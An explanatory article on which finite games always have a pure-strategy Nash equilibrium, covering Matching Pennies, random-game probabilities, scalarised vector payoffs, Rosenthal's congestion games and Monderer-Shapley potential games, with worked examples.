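# Which finite games always have a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, and when the guarantee survives scalarising vector payoffs

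## What is a pure-strategy equilibrium, and why can a game lack one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its basic model of a single encounter is the normal-form game, which consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every action profile. An action profile is a combination of actions, one per player. If two drivers each choose between two roads, the game has four action profiles, each with one payoff per driver.

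Game theory's central notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash introduced it in 1950. Some games have an equilibrium in which every player picks a single action, while others have one only if players randomise their choices.

### A game with a stable outcome

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a stable outcome without any randomness. In the version in Osborne's *Nash Equilibrium* (2004), the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay quiet or inform on the other. If both stay quiet, each serves one year. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. The payoffs below rank these results from 3 (free) to 0 (four years), with suspect 1's payoff first.

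| | Suspect 2 stays quiet | Suspect 2 informs |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1 stays quiet** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Suspect 1 informs** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are doing. If suspect 2 stays quiet, suspect 1 gets 3 by informing and 2 by staying quiet. If suspect 2 informs, suspect 1 gets 1 by informing and 0 by staying quiet. Informing is therefore suspect 1's best response either way, and by symmetry it is also suspect 2's. When both inform, each is playing a best response to the other, so the profile is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, or pure equilibrium for short.

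In symbols, write u_i(a) for player i's payoff at profile a, and (b, a_−i) for the profile in which player i plays b while everyone else keeps to a. Then a is a pure equilibrium if

u_i(a) ≥ u_i(b, a_−i) for every player i and every action b open to that player.

The condition considers only changes by one player at a time. Both suspects would prefer the outcome in which both stay quiet, but neither can bring it about alone, and if both were quiet, each would gain by switching. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every player than another outcome. The inequality also allows ties, so an outcome can be an equilibrium even if a player would do equally well by switching.

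### A game without one

Matching Pennies is just as small and has no pure equilibrium. Two people each show one side of a coin. Person 2 pays person 1 a dollar if the sides match, and person 1 pays person 2 a dollar if they differ.

| | Person 2 shows heads | Person 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Person 1 shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Person 1 shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If both people show heads, person 2 loses a dollar and would switch to tails. Person 1 would then be losing and would switch to tails as well. Person 2 would go back to heads and person 1 would follow, so both would be showing heads again. In each of the four cells, one person wants to switch, so no cell is a pure-strategy equilibrium.

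The game does have an equilibrium if players can randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and players judge it by its average payoff. A pure strategy puts probability 1 on one action. Suppose person 2 shows heads with probability q. Person 1 then expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, which are equal only when q = ½. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. If both toss fair coins, either action earns each of them 0 on average, so neither can gain by changing. This is the game's only equilibrium.

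Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof that shows why mixing is needed. It defines a rule for adjusting any profile of mixed strategies. The rule calculates how much each player would gain by switching entirely to each action, counting a loss as zero. It then shifts each player's probabilities towards the actions with positive gains and rescales them to add up to 1. The result is another mixed profile, and the rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the original profile makes only a small change in the result. The mixed profiles together form a solid region without holes, and by Brouwer's theorem any continuous map of such a region into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Nash showed that the rule leaves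 a profile unchanged exactly when no player has anything to gain, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

No similar argument works for pure strategies alone. The pure profiles are finitely many separate points, and a rule that moves players to better actions can change every profile to a different one, as in the Matching Pennies loop.

Whether the lack of a pure-strategy equilibrium matters depends on one's view of randomising. Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, gave two reasons to avoid it: mixed equilibria are generally hard to compute, and decision-makers are reluctant to leave an operational decision to chance.

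### Only each player's own ranking counts

Whether an action profile is a pure-strategy equilibrium depends only on how each player ranks the profiles. The size of the difference between two payoffs doesn't matter, nor does how one player's payoffs compare with another's. Osborne accordingly defines a game by the players' rankings and treats the payoff numbers as labels. If a player prefers a to b and b to c, the payoffs 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences as well as 100, 0 and −2 do.

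The equilibrium condition depends only on how each player ranks their own options while the others' choices stay fixed, which is less information than a full ranking of outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suspect 1 compares 3 with 2 in the left column and 1 with 0 in the right column, but never compares payoffs across columns. Adding 100 to both of suspect 1's payoffs in the right column changes which outcomes that suspect likes most, but informing is still the better choice in each column, so the pure equilibrium is unchanged.

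Mixed equilibria are more sensitive to the sizes of the payoffs, because they depend on average payoffs. Suppose person 1's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 9. In every cell, one person still wants to switch, so the game still has no pure equilibrium. But if person 2 shows heads with probability q, person 1 expects 10q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, and is indifferent only when q = 1/6. In the mixed equilibrium, person 2 therefore shows heads with probability 1/6 instead of 1/2.

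Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, studied changes that replace each payoff by some function of that payoff alone. The only such changes that preserve the full set of equilibria in every game, including mixed ones, multiply all of a player's payoffs by one positive number and add a constant that may vary with the others' actions. Pure equilibria are preserved under a wider range of changes. For example, cubing every payoff keeps the payoffs in the same order and so preserves every pure equilibrium, though it generally changes the mixed ones.

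### How often a random game has a pure equilibrium

Dresher's model estimates how common games like Matching Pennies are by drawing every payoff independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Whether a game has a pure equilibrium depends only on how each player ranks the payoffs. With two players and two actions each, this leaves four independent comparisons, each equally likely to go either way. Two determine which row is better for player 1 against each column, and two determine which column is better for player 2 against each row. Of the sixteen equally likely patterns, two are the Matching Pennies loop, one in each direction, and the other fourteen contain a pure equilibrium, so a random game of this size has one with probability 7/8.

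The probability that a random game has a pure-strategy equilibrium falls as games grow. Goldberg, Goldman and Newman published an exact formula for two players in 1968. It gives about 79% when each player has three actions, and approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the number of actions grows. Dresher proved that the limit is the same for any number of players, as long as the action sets of at least two of them grow.

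The number 1/e comes from counting pure equilibria. If player i has m_i actions, a given profile is a pure equilibrium when each player's action is the best of that player's m_i options, which has probability 1/(m_1 × … × m_n). The game has m_1 × … × m_n profiles, so the average number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the size of the game. In large games the profiles behave almost independently, and the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. The chance of no pure equilibrium therefore approaches 1/e. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, derive the same limit when the number of players grows and the number of actions stays bounded.

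The 63% figure depends heavily on the players' payoffs being independent. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) collects old and new results for five types of two-player game with n actions per player. In the table, A(i, j) is player 1's payoff when player 1 plays i and player 2 plays j. The limit for symmetric games comes from Stanford (1996), *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*.

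| Type of game | Player 2's payoff at (i, j) | Average number of pure equilibria | Chance of at least one, for large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | a separate random draw | 1 | 63% |
| Symmetric | A(j, i) | 2 − 1/n | 78% |
| Antisymmetric | −A(j, i) | 1 − 1/n | 63% |
| Zero-sum | −A(i, j) | (n!)²/(2n − 1)! | tends to 0 |
| Common-interest | A(i, j) | n²/(2n − 1) | 100%, at every n |

When each player has ten actions, about one in 9,000 random zero-sum games has a pure equilibrium, while random common-interest games have five on average.

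Other modelling choices also change this probability. Kultti, Salonen and Vartiainen (2010), in *On the number of pure Nash equilibria in random n-person games*, allowed players to be indifferent between actions. If every pattern of best responses, ties included, is equally likely, the probability of a pure equilibrium tends to 1 as the action sets grow. Pradelski and Tarbush instead let players tolerate a small loss. For any fixed tolerance, however small, a random game with independent payoffs almost certainly has an approximate pure equilibrium once it has enough players. A particular game may still lack one. In Matching Pennies, one player can always gain two dollars by switching, so the game has no approximate pure equilibrium for any tolerance below two dollars.

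These frequencies are averages over randomly drawn games, but payoffs in real traffic networks and markets are not drawn from a distribution. Someone analysing a particular game or designing a system wants a guarantee that a pure equilibrium exists, which requires theorems of the form "every game with this structure has one". The table suggests that such structures exist, since the chance of a pure equilibrium ranges from almost zero to certainty depending on how the players' payoffs are related. A finite common-interest game always has one, because the table of shared payoffs has a largest entry and no player can gain by moving away from it. Common interest is a very strong assumption, however. Robert Rosenthal's 1973 theorem, which founded the subject, guarantees a pure equilibrium for players who compete for shared resources such as roads.

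### Payoffs with several parts

So far each payoff has been a single number, but many decisions involve several quantities that do not obviously reduce to one. A commuter choosing between driving and cycling cares about both time and money. Driving is faster but requires paying for fuel, and the time it saves depends on how many other people drive, so the commuters are playing a game. Each commuter's payoff is naturally a pair, such as (time saved, money saved). A vector-payoff game, often called a multi-objective normal-form game in the literature, is a normal-form game in which each player receives a list of numbers, one per objective.

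We need a rule for trading time against money to say which pair a commuter prefers. A scalarising utility function does this by turning a player's payoff vector into one number. The simplest kind is linear, a weighted sum such as 0.7 × time + 0.3 × money. Applying each player's function to every vector in the table gives an ordinary game with single-number payoffs, called the scalarised game.

Randomness complicates this because a player can average payoffs before or after scalarising them. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, illustrate the difference with a commuter who wants to balance two objectives and has the utility function u(p₁, p₂) = p₁ × p₂. The outcome is (0, 2) on half the days and (2, 0) on the other half.

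- Scalarise first and then average: ½ × u(0, 2) + ½ × u(2, 0) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0.
- Average first and then scalarise: the average vector is (1, 1), and u(1, 1) = 1.

The papers call the first quantity expected scalarised returns (ESR) and the second scalarised expected returns (SER). In plainer terms, they are expected utility and the utility of the average. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, say the choice depends on whether each play matters or only the average over many plays. Expected utility is right for a commuter who minds every bad trip. The utility of the average is right for one who looks at the month's total time and spending. The two quantities are equal for linear utility functions, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

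When the utility function is nonlinear, whether players maximise expected utility or the utility of their average payoff can determine whether an equilibrium exists. Under expected utility, the players are playing the scalarised game, which is finite, so Nash's theorem guarantees at least a mixed equilibrium. Under the utility of the average, that guarantee fails, and Rădulescu and colleagues give examples with no equilibrium of any kind. The commuter example suggests why. If the two outcomes come from driving and cycling, each action alone is worth 0 and alternating between them is worth 1. Someone who cares about the monthly average will never settle on either, even though switching from one to the other gains nothing.

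Whether a player can profit from blending outcomes in this way depends on the shape of the utility function. A function is quasiconvex if, along the straight line between any two points, it never rises above the higher of its two end values, and quasiconcave if it never drops below the lower one. Between (0, 2) and (2, 0), the function p₁ × p₂ climbs from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, so it is not quasiconvex. It is quasiconcave when payoffs are never negative, and a player who has it likes balance. The function p₁² + p₂² starts at 4 on the same line, dips to 2 and returns to 4. It is quasiconvex, and a player who has it prefers extremes. Linear functions are both. With a single objective, every increasing function is also both, so the distinction matters only when there are two or more objectives. It matters for pure equilibria because a player with a quasiconvex utility function never gains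 by mixing.

This leaves two questions. Which classes of finite game always have a pure equilibrium? And if a game has vector payoffs, such as time and money, and each objective alone would give a game in such a class, when does the game still have a pure equilibrium after the players combine the objectives into a single payoff?

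## What did Rosenthal prove in 1973?

Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, described a class of games in which players choose among shared resources, and proved that every game in the class has at least one pure equilibrium. Game theorists now call them congestion games.

### The model

A congestion game has n players and t resources, which Rosenthal called primary factors. A factor can be anything several players can use at once, such as a stretch of road or a machine. Each player has a list of allowed strategies, which may differ from other players' lists, and each strategy is a subset of the factors.

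Once everyone has chosen, let x_k be the number of players whose subset contains factor k. Each of those players pays the same cost, c_k(x_k), for using it. A player's total cost is the sum over the factors they use:

cost to player i = Σ c_k(x_k), over all factors k in player i's subset.

Players want low costs, so a player's payoff is minus their cost.

With three players, three numbers fully describe a factor: its cost per user when one, two or three players use it. The cost does not depend on who the users are or what other factors they have chosen.

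Rosenthal had two applications in mind. In road traffic, the factors are stretches of road, a strategy is a route, and the cost of a stretch is the time it takes to drive. In the other application, firms share the set-up costs of facilities, and the charge to each firm depends on how many use the same facility. The theorem applies whether an extra user raises the cost to the others, as usually happens on a road, or lowers it, as can happen with a shared facility.

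### Three drivers and two roads

Suppose three drivers make the same trip each morning. The short road takes each driver 10 minutes if one uses it, 20 if two do, and 30 if all three do. The ring road takes 32 minutes however many use it.

If all three start on the ring road, one driver can switch to the short road and cut their time from 32 minutes to 10. The second can then cut theirs from 32 to 20, and the third from 32 to 30. Nobody wants to go back, since the ring road would take 32 minutes instead of 30, so this is a pure equilibrium.

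Rosenthal's proof uses a sum that tracks these savings. For each factor, the sum includes its cost with one user, its cost with two users, and so on up to the current number of users. With two cars on the short road and one on the ring road, the sum is (10 + 20) + 32 = 62.

| Cars on the short road | Time on the short road | Rosenthal's sum | Total time of the three drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32 + 32 + 32 = 96 | 96 |
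| 1 | 10 | 10 + 32 + 32 = 74 | 74 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 + 20 + 32 = 62 | 72 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 | 90 |

The sum falls by 22, then 12, then 2, exactly the number of minutes each driver saves by switching. A function whose changes match every player's gain from switching in this way is called a potential, and this one is now named after Rosenthal.

Rosenthal's sum differs from the drivers' total time. The last switch saves one driver 2 minutes but delays each of the other two by 10 minutes, so the total rises from 72 to 90 while the sum falls. The sum leaves out the delay that a driver causes to others, which the driver also ignores. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) treats finding the lowest sum and finding the lowest total cost as two separate problems.

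### The proof

Write Φ(a) for Rosenthal's sum at an action profile a:

Φ(a) = Σ [c_k(1) + c_k(2) + … + c_k(x_k)], over all factors k from 1 to t.

A factor that nobody uses contributes zero. The game has finitely many profiles, so at least one of them minimises Φ. The proof shows that any such profile is a pure equilibrium.

If one player in any profile switches from a subset S to a subset T while the others keep their strategies, the effect on each bracket depends on whether its factor belongs to S, to T or to both.

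- If factor k is in both subsets, or in neither, its number of users stays the same and so does its bracket.
- If it is in T but not in S, it gains a user, and its bracket gains one term, c_k(x_k + 1).
- If it is in S but not in T, it loses a user, and its bracket loses its last term, c_k(x_k).

When we subtract the old sum from the new one, all the other terms cancel. Mathematicians call this telescoping. What remains is

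When one player switches from the set of factors S to the set T, the potential changes by Φ(after) − Φ(before) = Σ c_k(x_k + 1) over factors in T but not S, minus Σ c_k(x_k) over factors in S but not T, where x_k is the number of players using factor k before the switch.

The switching player's own cost changes by the same amount. They stop paying c_k(x_k) for each factor they leave and start paying c_k(x_k + 1) for each factor they join, where the extra 1 is the player themselves. For factors in both subsets they pay what they paid before. Therefore

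Φ(after) − Φ(before) = the player's cost after − the player's cost before.

A profile that minimises Φ must be an equilibrium. If it were not, some player could lower their cost by switching, and the switch would lower Φ by the same amount, which is impossible because Φ is already at its minimum. In a companion paper, *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers* (1973), Rosenthal wrote out this argument for travellers who each choose a path through a road network.

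We can also see why the sum works by imagining that the players arrive one at a time and each pays for a factor only once, on joining it. The first user of factor k pays c_k(1), the second pays c_k(2), and so on, so the total paid is Φ. The order of arrival doesn't affect this total, so we can treat any player as the last to arrive. The last player pays exactly the current cost of every factor they use. Φ is therefore that player's cost plus an amount that depends only on the other players' choices, so a change of strategy that lowers the player's cost lowers Φ by the same amount.

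Rosenthal adapted the sum from an older way of modelling traffic. In the 1950s, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, among others, had treated traffic as a continuous flow. The equilibrium in such models minimises the total area under the roads' cost curves, from zero up to the flow on each road. Rosenthal's sum replaces each area with a row of columns, one for each traveller on that road.

The change matters because travellers cannot be split. In one of Rosenthal's examples, six people leave the same place for six different destinations. Each can take a private road, which costs 40 times the square of its traffic, or a road shared by all six, which costs 7 plus its traffic. In the continuous model, each person's traffic splits evenly between the two roads, because both then cost 10 (40 × ¼ on the private road and 7 + 3 on the shared road). When each person must choose one road, all six take the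 shared road at a cost of 13 each, because the private road would cost 40. The traffic on the shared road is then 6, twice what the continuous model predicts.

### What the proof does not need

Rosenthal pointed out that the argument does not require costs to be positive or to rise with use. Milchtaich (2013) explains in *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* that a negative cost means using the factor benefits the player. The strategy lists can also be arbitrary, so S and T could be any two subsets of the factors. They need not form routes or have the same size.

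Rosenthal's proof applies even when costs fall with use, as they do when users share set-up costs. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) studied users who build a network together and split the cost of each link equally among those who use it. If a link costs 66, a single user pays 66, two users pay 33 each, and three pay 22 each.

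In their main example, scaled to three firms, the firms can split the cost of a 66 link equally, or each can build its own, which would cost firm A 60, firm B 30 and firm C 20. If all three share, each pays 22, so firm C leaves to pay 20. The other two now pay 33 each, so firm B leaves to pay 30. Firm A would then pay the full 66, so it leaves to pay 60. Rosenthal's sum starts at 66 + 33 + 22 = 121 and falls to 119, 116 and 110, again by exactly what each departing firm saves. In the only equilibrium, the firms spend 110 in total, although sharing would have cost 66.

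Anshelevich and colleagues also used Rosenthal's sum to show that, with k users, some pure equilibrium costs at most 1 + ½ + … + 1/k times as much as the cheapest network, or about 1.83 times with three users. Suppose users start from the cheapest network and make profitable switches until nobody wants to move. The sum starts at no more than that multiple of the cheapest network's cost and falls with every switch. Since the sum is never less than what the users pay in total, the final network costs no more than the sum's starting value.

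### What the proof needs

The proof requires that every user of a factor face the same cost and that this cost depend only on the number of users. If players face different costs for the same factor, the sum of their costs on arrival generally depends on the order in which they arrive, so Φ no longer has a single value. The order also matters if some users add more to the cost than others, as when a lorry slows traffic more than a car does.

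Dropping either condition removes the guarantee. Milchtaich proved that every finite game can be represented as a game with player-specific costs, and also as one in which players add different amounts to congestion. Both classes therefore include games with no pure-strategy equilibrium, such as Matching Pennies. This holds even if costs never fall with use and all players travel between the same two points.

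A player's total cost must also be the sum of the costs of the factors they use, because the proof matches the change in each factor's term of the potential function with that factor's cost to the player. If a player's cost depended only on the worst factor in their subset, for example, it would generally not change by the same amount as the potential function.

Finally, each player must choose only one subset. Rosenthal gave an example in which a taxi dispatcher controls two cabs and wants to minimise their combined cost, and an independent driver controls one vehicle. Each vehicle takes either road 1, which costs each user 2x + 3 when x vehicles use it, or road 2, which costs each user 0, 6 or 7 when one, two or three vehicles use it. The cabs have a different destination from the driver, and each cab on road 1 incurs a further cost of 4 for every cab on that road. The table gives the driver's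 cost and then the dispatcher's.

| | Both cabs on road 1 | One cab on each road | Both cabs on road 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver on road 1** | 9, 34 | 7, 11 | 5, 12 |
| **Driver on road 2** | 0, 30 | 6, 15 | 7, 14 |

If the driver takes road 1, the dispatcher does best to split the cabs. The driver then prefers road 2, the dispatcher responds by sending both cabs there, and the driver goes back to road 1. The dispatcher splits the cabs again, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

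Three independent drivers on the same roads would have a pure-strategy equilibrium. When the driver is on road 1 and both cabs are on road 2, each cab has a cost of 6. A cab that moved to road 1 would have a cost of 7 + 4 = 11, so a cabbie acting alone would stay. But the move would cut the other cab's cost from 6 to 0, so the dispatcher, who bears both costs, would gain 1 by making it. Rosenthal's sum would rise by 5, the moving cab's extra cost, so it no longer falls whenever the person deciding gains.

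### An equilibrium need not minimise the sum

Every profile that minimises Φ is an equilibrium, but some equilibria do not minimise Φ. Rosenthal showed this using a game with two players and six factors. Player 1 chooses between the subsets {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and player 2 between {1, 5} and {2, 6}. Factors 1 and 2 each cost a player 1 if used alone and 4 if shared. Factors 3, 4 and 5 are free, and factor 6 costs 1. The table gives player 1's cost, player 2's cost and the value of Φ.

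| | Player 2 uses {1, 5} | Player 2 uses {2, 6} |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses {1, 3}** | 4, 4 (Φ = 5) | 1, 2 (Φ = 3) |
| **Player 1 uses {2, 4}** | 1, 1 (Φ = 2) | 4, 5 (Φ = 6) |

The players want to avoid each other on factors 1 and 2, and both profiles in which they do are equilibria. In the top right cell, switching would take player 1 from 1 to 4 and player 2 from 2 to 4. In the bottom left cell, it would take player 1 from 1 to 4 and player 2 from 1 to 5.

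Only the bottom left cell minimises Φ. The top right cell is also an equilibrium, because a switch by player 1 alone raises Φ from 3 to 6 and a switch by player 2 alone raises it to 5. Both players would have to switch at once to reach the bottom left cell. An equilibrium requires only that no single player's switch lowers Φ, so it can be a local minimum of Φ without being the global minimum. Here the top right cell is also the worse outcome, because player 2 has a cost of 2 instead of 1 and player 1 is no better off.

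The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 uses {1, 3} with probability 2/3 and player 2 uses each subset with probability 1/2. Player 2 then expects to pay 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 3 for {1, 5} and 2 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 3 for {2, 6}. Player 1 expects to pay 2.5 for either subset, so neither player can gain by changing. Both pay more on average than in either pure equilibrium, because half the time they use the same factor.

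## Which games does the potential argument cover?

Rosenthal's proof uses only the fact that when a single player switches strategy, the sum Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. Any finite game with such a function has a pure equilibrium, whether or not its players share roads or facilities. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley built a general theory on this property in their 1996 paper *Potential Games* and showed that much weaker versions of it also guarantee a pure equilibrium.

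Their theory uses payoffs, which players want to raise, instead of costs, so a potential P rises when a player gains. For a congestion game, P is −Φ.

### Four kinds of potential

A potential assigns one number, P(a), to every action profile a. When player i changes action and the other players keep theirs, Δu_i is the change in player i's payoff and ΔP is the change in P.

| Kind of potential | What must hold for every switch by a single player |
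|---|---|
| Exact | Δu_i = ΔP |
| Weighted | Δu_i = w_i × ΔP, where w_i is a fixed positive number for each player |
| Ordinal | Δu_i > 0 exactly when ΔP > 0 |
| Generalised ordinal | if Δu_i > 0, then ΔP > 0 |

Each condition implies those below it, but not those above. The number of informers is an exact potential for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a suspect who switches to informing gains 1, whatever the other does, and raises that number by 1.

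If two friends each get 1 for choosing the same café and 0 otherwise, their common payoff is an exact potential for the game. If the second friend gets 2 for meeting instead of 1, the game has no exact potential, but the first friend's payoff is a weighted potential, with weight 1 for the first friend and 2 for the second.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has an ordinal potential but no weighted potential if suspect 1 gets 5 instead of 3 for informing on a quiet partner. Suspect 1 then gains 3 from informing if the partner is quiet and 1 if the partner informs, while suspect 2 always gains 1. No weights can make these gains match the changes in a single function, but the number of informers still rises whenever a suspect gains by switching and falls whenever a suspect loses by switching.

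Generalised ordinal potentials allow for ties. Suppose we change Matching Pennies so that both people win a dollar when person 1 shows tails and person 2 shows heads, where person 1 would normally lose a dollar.

| | Person 2 shows heads | Person 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Person 1 shows heads** | 1, −1 (P = 0) | −1, 1 (P = 1) |
| **Person 1 shows tails** | 1, 1 (P = 3) | 1, −1 (P = 2) |

Every profitable switch raises P, but the game has no ordinal potential. An ordinal potential would have to give both cells in the left column the same value, because person 1 is indifferent between them. It would also have to rise with each of the three profitable switches that lead from the top left cell to the bottom left one, so the two values could not be equal.

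A finite game with any of the four kinds of potential has a pure equilibrium, because Rosenthal's argument works for the profile with the highest value of P and needs only the weakest condition in the table.

### Switching that always ends

Suppose players make profitable switches one at a time, in any order. If the game has a generalised ordinal potential P, then P rises with every switch, so no profile can occur twice. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so the sequence must stop, and it can stop only where nobody has a profitable switch, which is a pure equilibrium. A game in which every such sequence ends has what Monderer and Shapley called the finite improvement property.

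They also proved the converse: if every such sequence in a finite game ends, the game has a generalised ordinal potential. One such potential assigns each profile the length of the longest sequence of profitable switches leading to it. This length is finite because a sequence that returned to an earlier profile could repeat the same loop forever. If a profitable switch leads from a to b, adding it to the longest sequence that reaches a gives a sequence to b with one more switch, so the value at b is higher than the value at a, as the definition requires. In the altered Matching Pennies game, this method gives the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the table.

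The potential argument covers exactly the finite games in which profitable switching cannot go on for ever. Other games can still have a pure equilibrium. Suppose each player in Matching Pennies can also put their coin away, and no money changes hands if either does. If both put their coins away, neither can gain by bringing one out alone, so this is a pure equilibrium. But two players who start with coins showing can still take turns switching profitably for ever, so the game has no potential of any kind.

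### Testing for an exact potential

Monderer and Shapley showed how to test whether a game has an exact potential using only its payoffs. The test uses cycles in which two players move while everyone else's actions stay fixed. The first player switches actions, then the second does, then the first switches back, and finally the second switches back. The game has an exact potential if and only if, in every such cycle, the four changes in the moving player's payoff add up to zero.

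The table shows the results of the test for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for the version in which suspect 1 gets 5 for informing on a quiet partner. In each game, both suspects start out quiet.

| Switch | Prisoner's Dilemma | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect 1 informs | 2 → 3: +1 | 2 → 5: +3 |
| Suspect 2 informs | 0 → 1: +1 | 0 → 1: +1 |
| Suspect 1 goes quiet again | 1 → 0: −1 | 1 → 0: −1 |
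| Suspect 2 goes quiet again | 3 → 2: −1 | 3 → 2: −1 |
| **Sum** | **0** | **2** |

The Prisoner's Dilemma passes and the altered version fails, although each has a pure equilibrium in which both suspects inform. In Matching Pennies, the moving player gains two dollars at each of the four steps, so the sum is 8.

A game with an exact potential passes the four-step cycle test because the four payoff changes equal the four changes in P, which sum to zero when P returns to its starting value. Conversely, Monderer and Shapley showed that if the payoff changes around every four-step cycle sum to zero, so do those around every longer cycle. We can then pick any starting profile, give it the value 0, and define P(a) as the sum of the moving players' payoff changes along a path from there to a. Every path gives the same sum, because going out along one path and back along another with a different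 sum would form a cycle whose sum is not zero.

Sandholm's *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (2009) gives another test for an exact potential. It splits a game with p players into 2^p component games, one for each set of "active" players whose choices affect payoffs. The game has an exact potential if and only if all the active players in each component have identical payoffs. Adding up these shared payoffs across the components gives the potential.

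*On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy, 2024) gives a test for exact potentials based on pairs of players who move one after the other. For each pair, the test adds the first mover's change in cost to the second mover's. The game has an exact potential if and only if, for every pair, the total for a move from z to z′ always equals the total for a move from zero to z′ minus the total for a move from zero to z. The test requires either that each player's action set contain zero and be symmetric around it, or that the cost functions be defined for all real numbers. In a finite game, following a path from a fixed profile already yields the potential. The test is more useful when actions are continuous and multidimensional, because it needs no derivatives or integrals. The paper also gives sufficient conditions for ordinal and generalised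 ordinal potentials, which have fewer such tests.

One of its examples is a market in which each firm chooses how much to produce. The price is a − b × total output and each unit costs c to make, so firm i's profit from producing x_i is (a − b × total output) × x_i − c × x_i. If the firms enter the market one at a time, the potential is the sum of the profits each would earn on entering if no more firms followed. Rosenthal's sum was built the same way, by adding drivers to a road one by one, although the firms here are not choosing from a list of shared resources.

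### Rewriting a potential game as a congestion game

Every congestion game has an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential can be rewritten as a congestion game with the same players, actions and payoffs.

The construction starts by splitting each payoff in two. When player i switches alone, u_i and P change by the same amount, so the difference u_i − P stays the same. That difference can therefore depend only on the other players' actions:

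u_i(a) = P(a) + d_i(a_−i).

The first part, P, is a common interest because all players receive it equally. Player i has no influence over the second part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, P is the number of informers. Subtracting P from suspect 1's payoffs leaves 2 when suspect 2 is quiet and −1 when suspect 2 informs, whatever suspect 1 does.

Each part then needs its own resources. The common-interest part has one resource for each action profile, and each player uses every resource whose profile contains their chosen action. Only the resource for the profile actually chosen is used by all players. The resource for profile a gives each user P(a) when every player uses it, and zero otherwise.

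For the second part, there is one resource for each player i and each combination of the others' actions. Player i always uses it, and each other player uses it unless they play their action in that combination. Player i is therefore its only user exactly when the others play that combination. The resource gives a payoff of d_i when it has one user and zero when it has more.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives eight resources. The table shows payments, which are costs with the sign reversed.

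| Resource | Suspect 1 uses it | Suspect 2 uses it | Pays a lone user | Pays each of two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both quiet | when quiet | when quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Only suspect 1 informs | when informing | when quiet | 0 | 1 |
| Only suspect 2 informs | when quiet | when informing | 0 | 1 |
| Both inform | when informing | when informing | 0 | 2 |
| Suspect 1, if 2 is quiet | always | when informing | 2 | 0 |
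| Suspect 1, if 2 informs | always | when quiet | −1 | 0 |
| Suspect 2, if 1 is quiet | when informing | always | 2 | 0 |
| Suspect 2, if 1 informs | when quiet | always | −1 | 0 |

If only suspect 1 informs, the two suspects share the second resource, which gives each 1. Suspect 1 is alone on the fifth resource and receives another 2, while suspect 2 is alone on the eighth and loses 1. The totals are 3 and 0, as in the original game. The other three profiles also reproduce the original payoffs.

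Rosenthal's congestion games are therefore the same as finite exact potential games, up to relabelling. But the resources in a rewritten game may not correspond to anything real. With n players and m actions each, the construction uses mⁿ + n × mⁿ⁻¹ resources, which is more than the mⁿ action profiles in the original table. Describing a game as a congestion game is helpful when a few real resources determine all the payoffs.

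Milchtaich strengthened the result by showing that the resources can always be the links of a road network. All players travel between the same two points, the cost of a link never falls as more players use it, and some links are open only to certain players.

### Players of unequal size

In Rosenthal's model, every user adds the same amount to congestion. In a weighted congestion game, each player has a size, and the cost of a resource depends on its load, the total size of its users. A car might have size 1 and a lorry size 2. Some authors multiply each player's cost by that player's size, which leaves the pure equilibria unchanged.

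When vehicles differ in size, the cost function determines whether the order of arrival affects Rosenthal's sum. Suppose the cost of a road equals its load, and each vehicle's cost is that load times its own size.

- If the car arrives first, it pays 1 × 1 and the lorry then pays 2 × 3, for a total of 7.
- If the lorry arrives first, it pays 2 × 2 and the car then pays 1 × 3, again a total of 7.

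If the cost is the square of the load, the totals are 1 + 18 = 19 and 8 + 9 = 17, so the sum depends on the order. The order makes no difference when costs are affine (a × load + b). Fotakis and colleagues used this to show that weighted congestion games with affine costs have an exact potential, and therefore a pure equilibrium.

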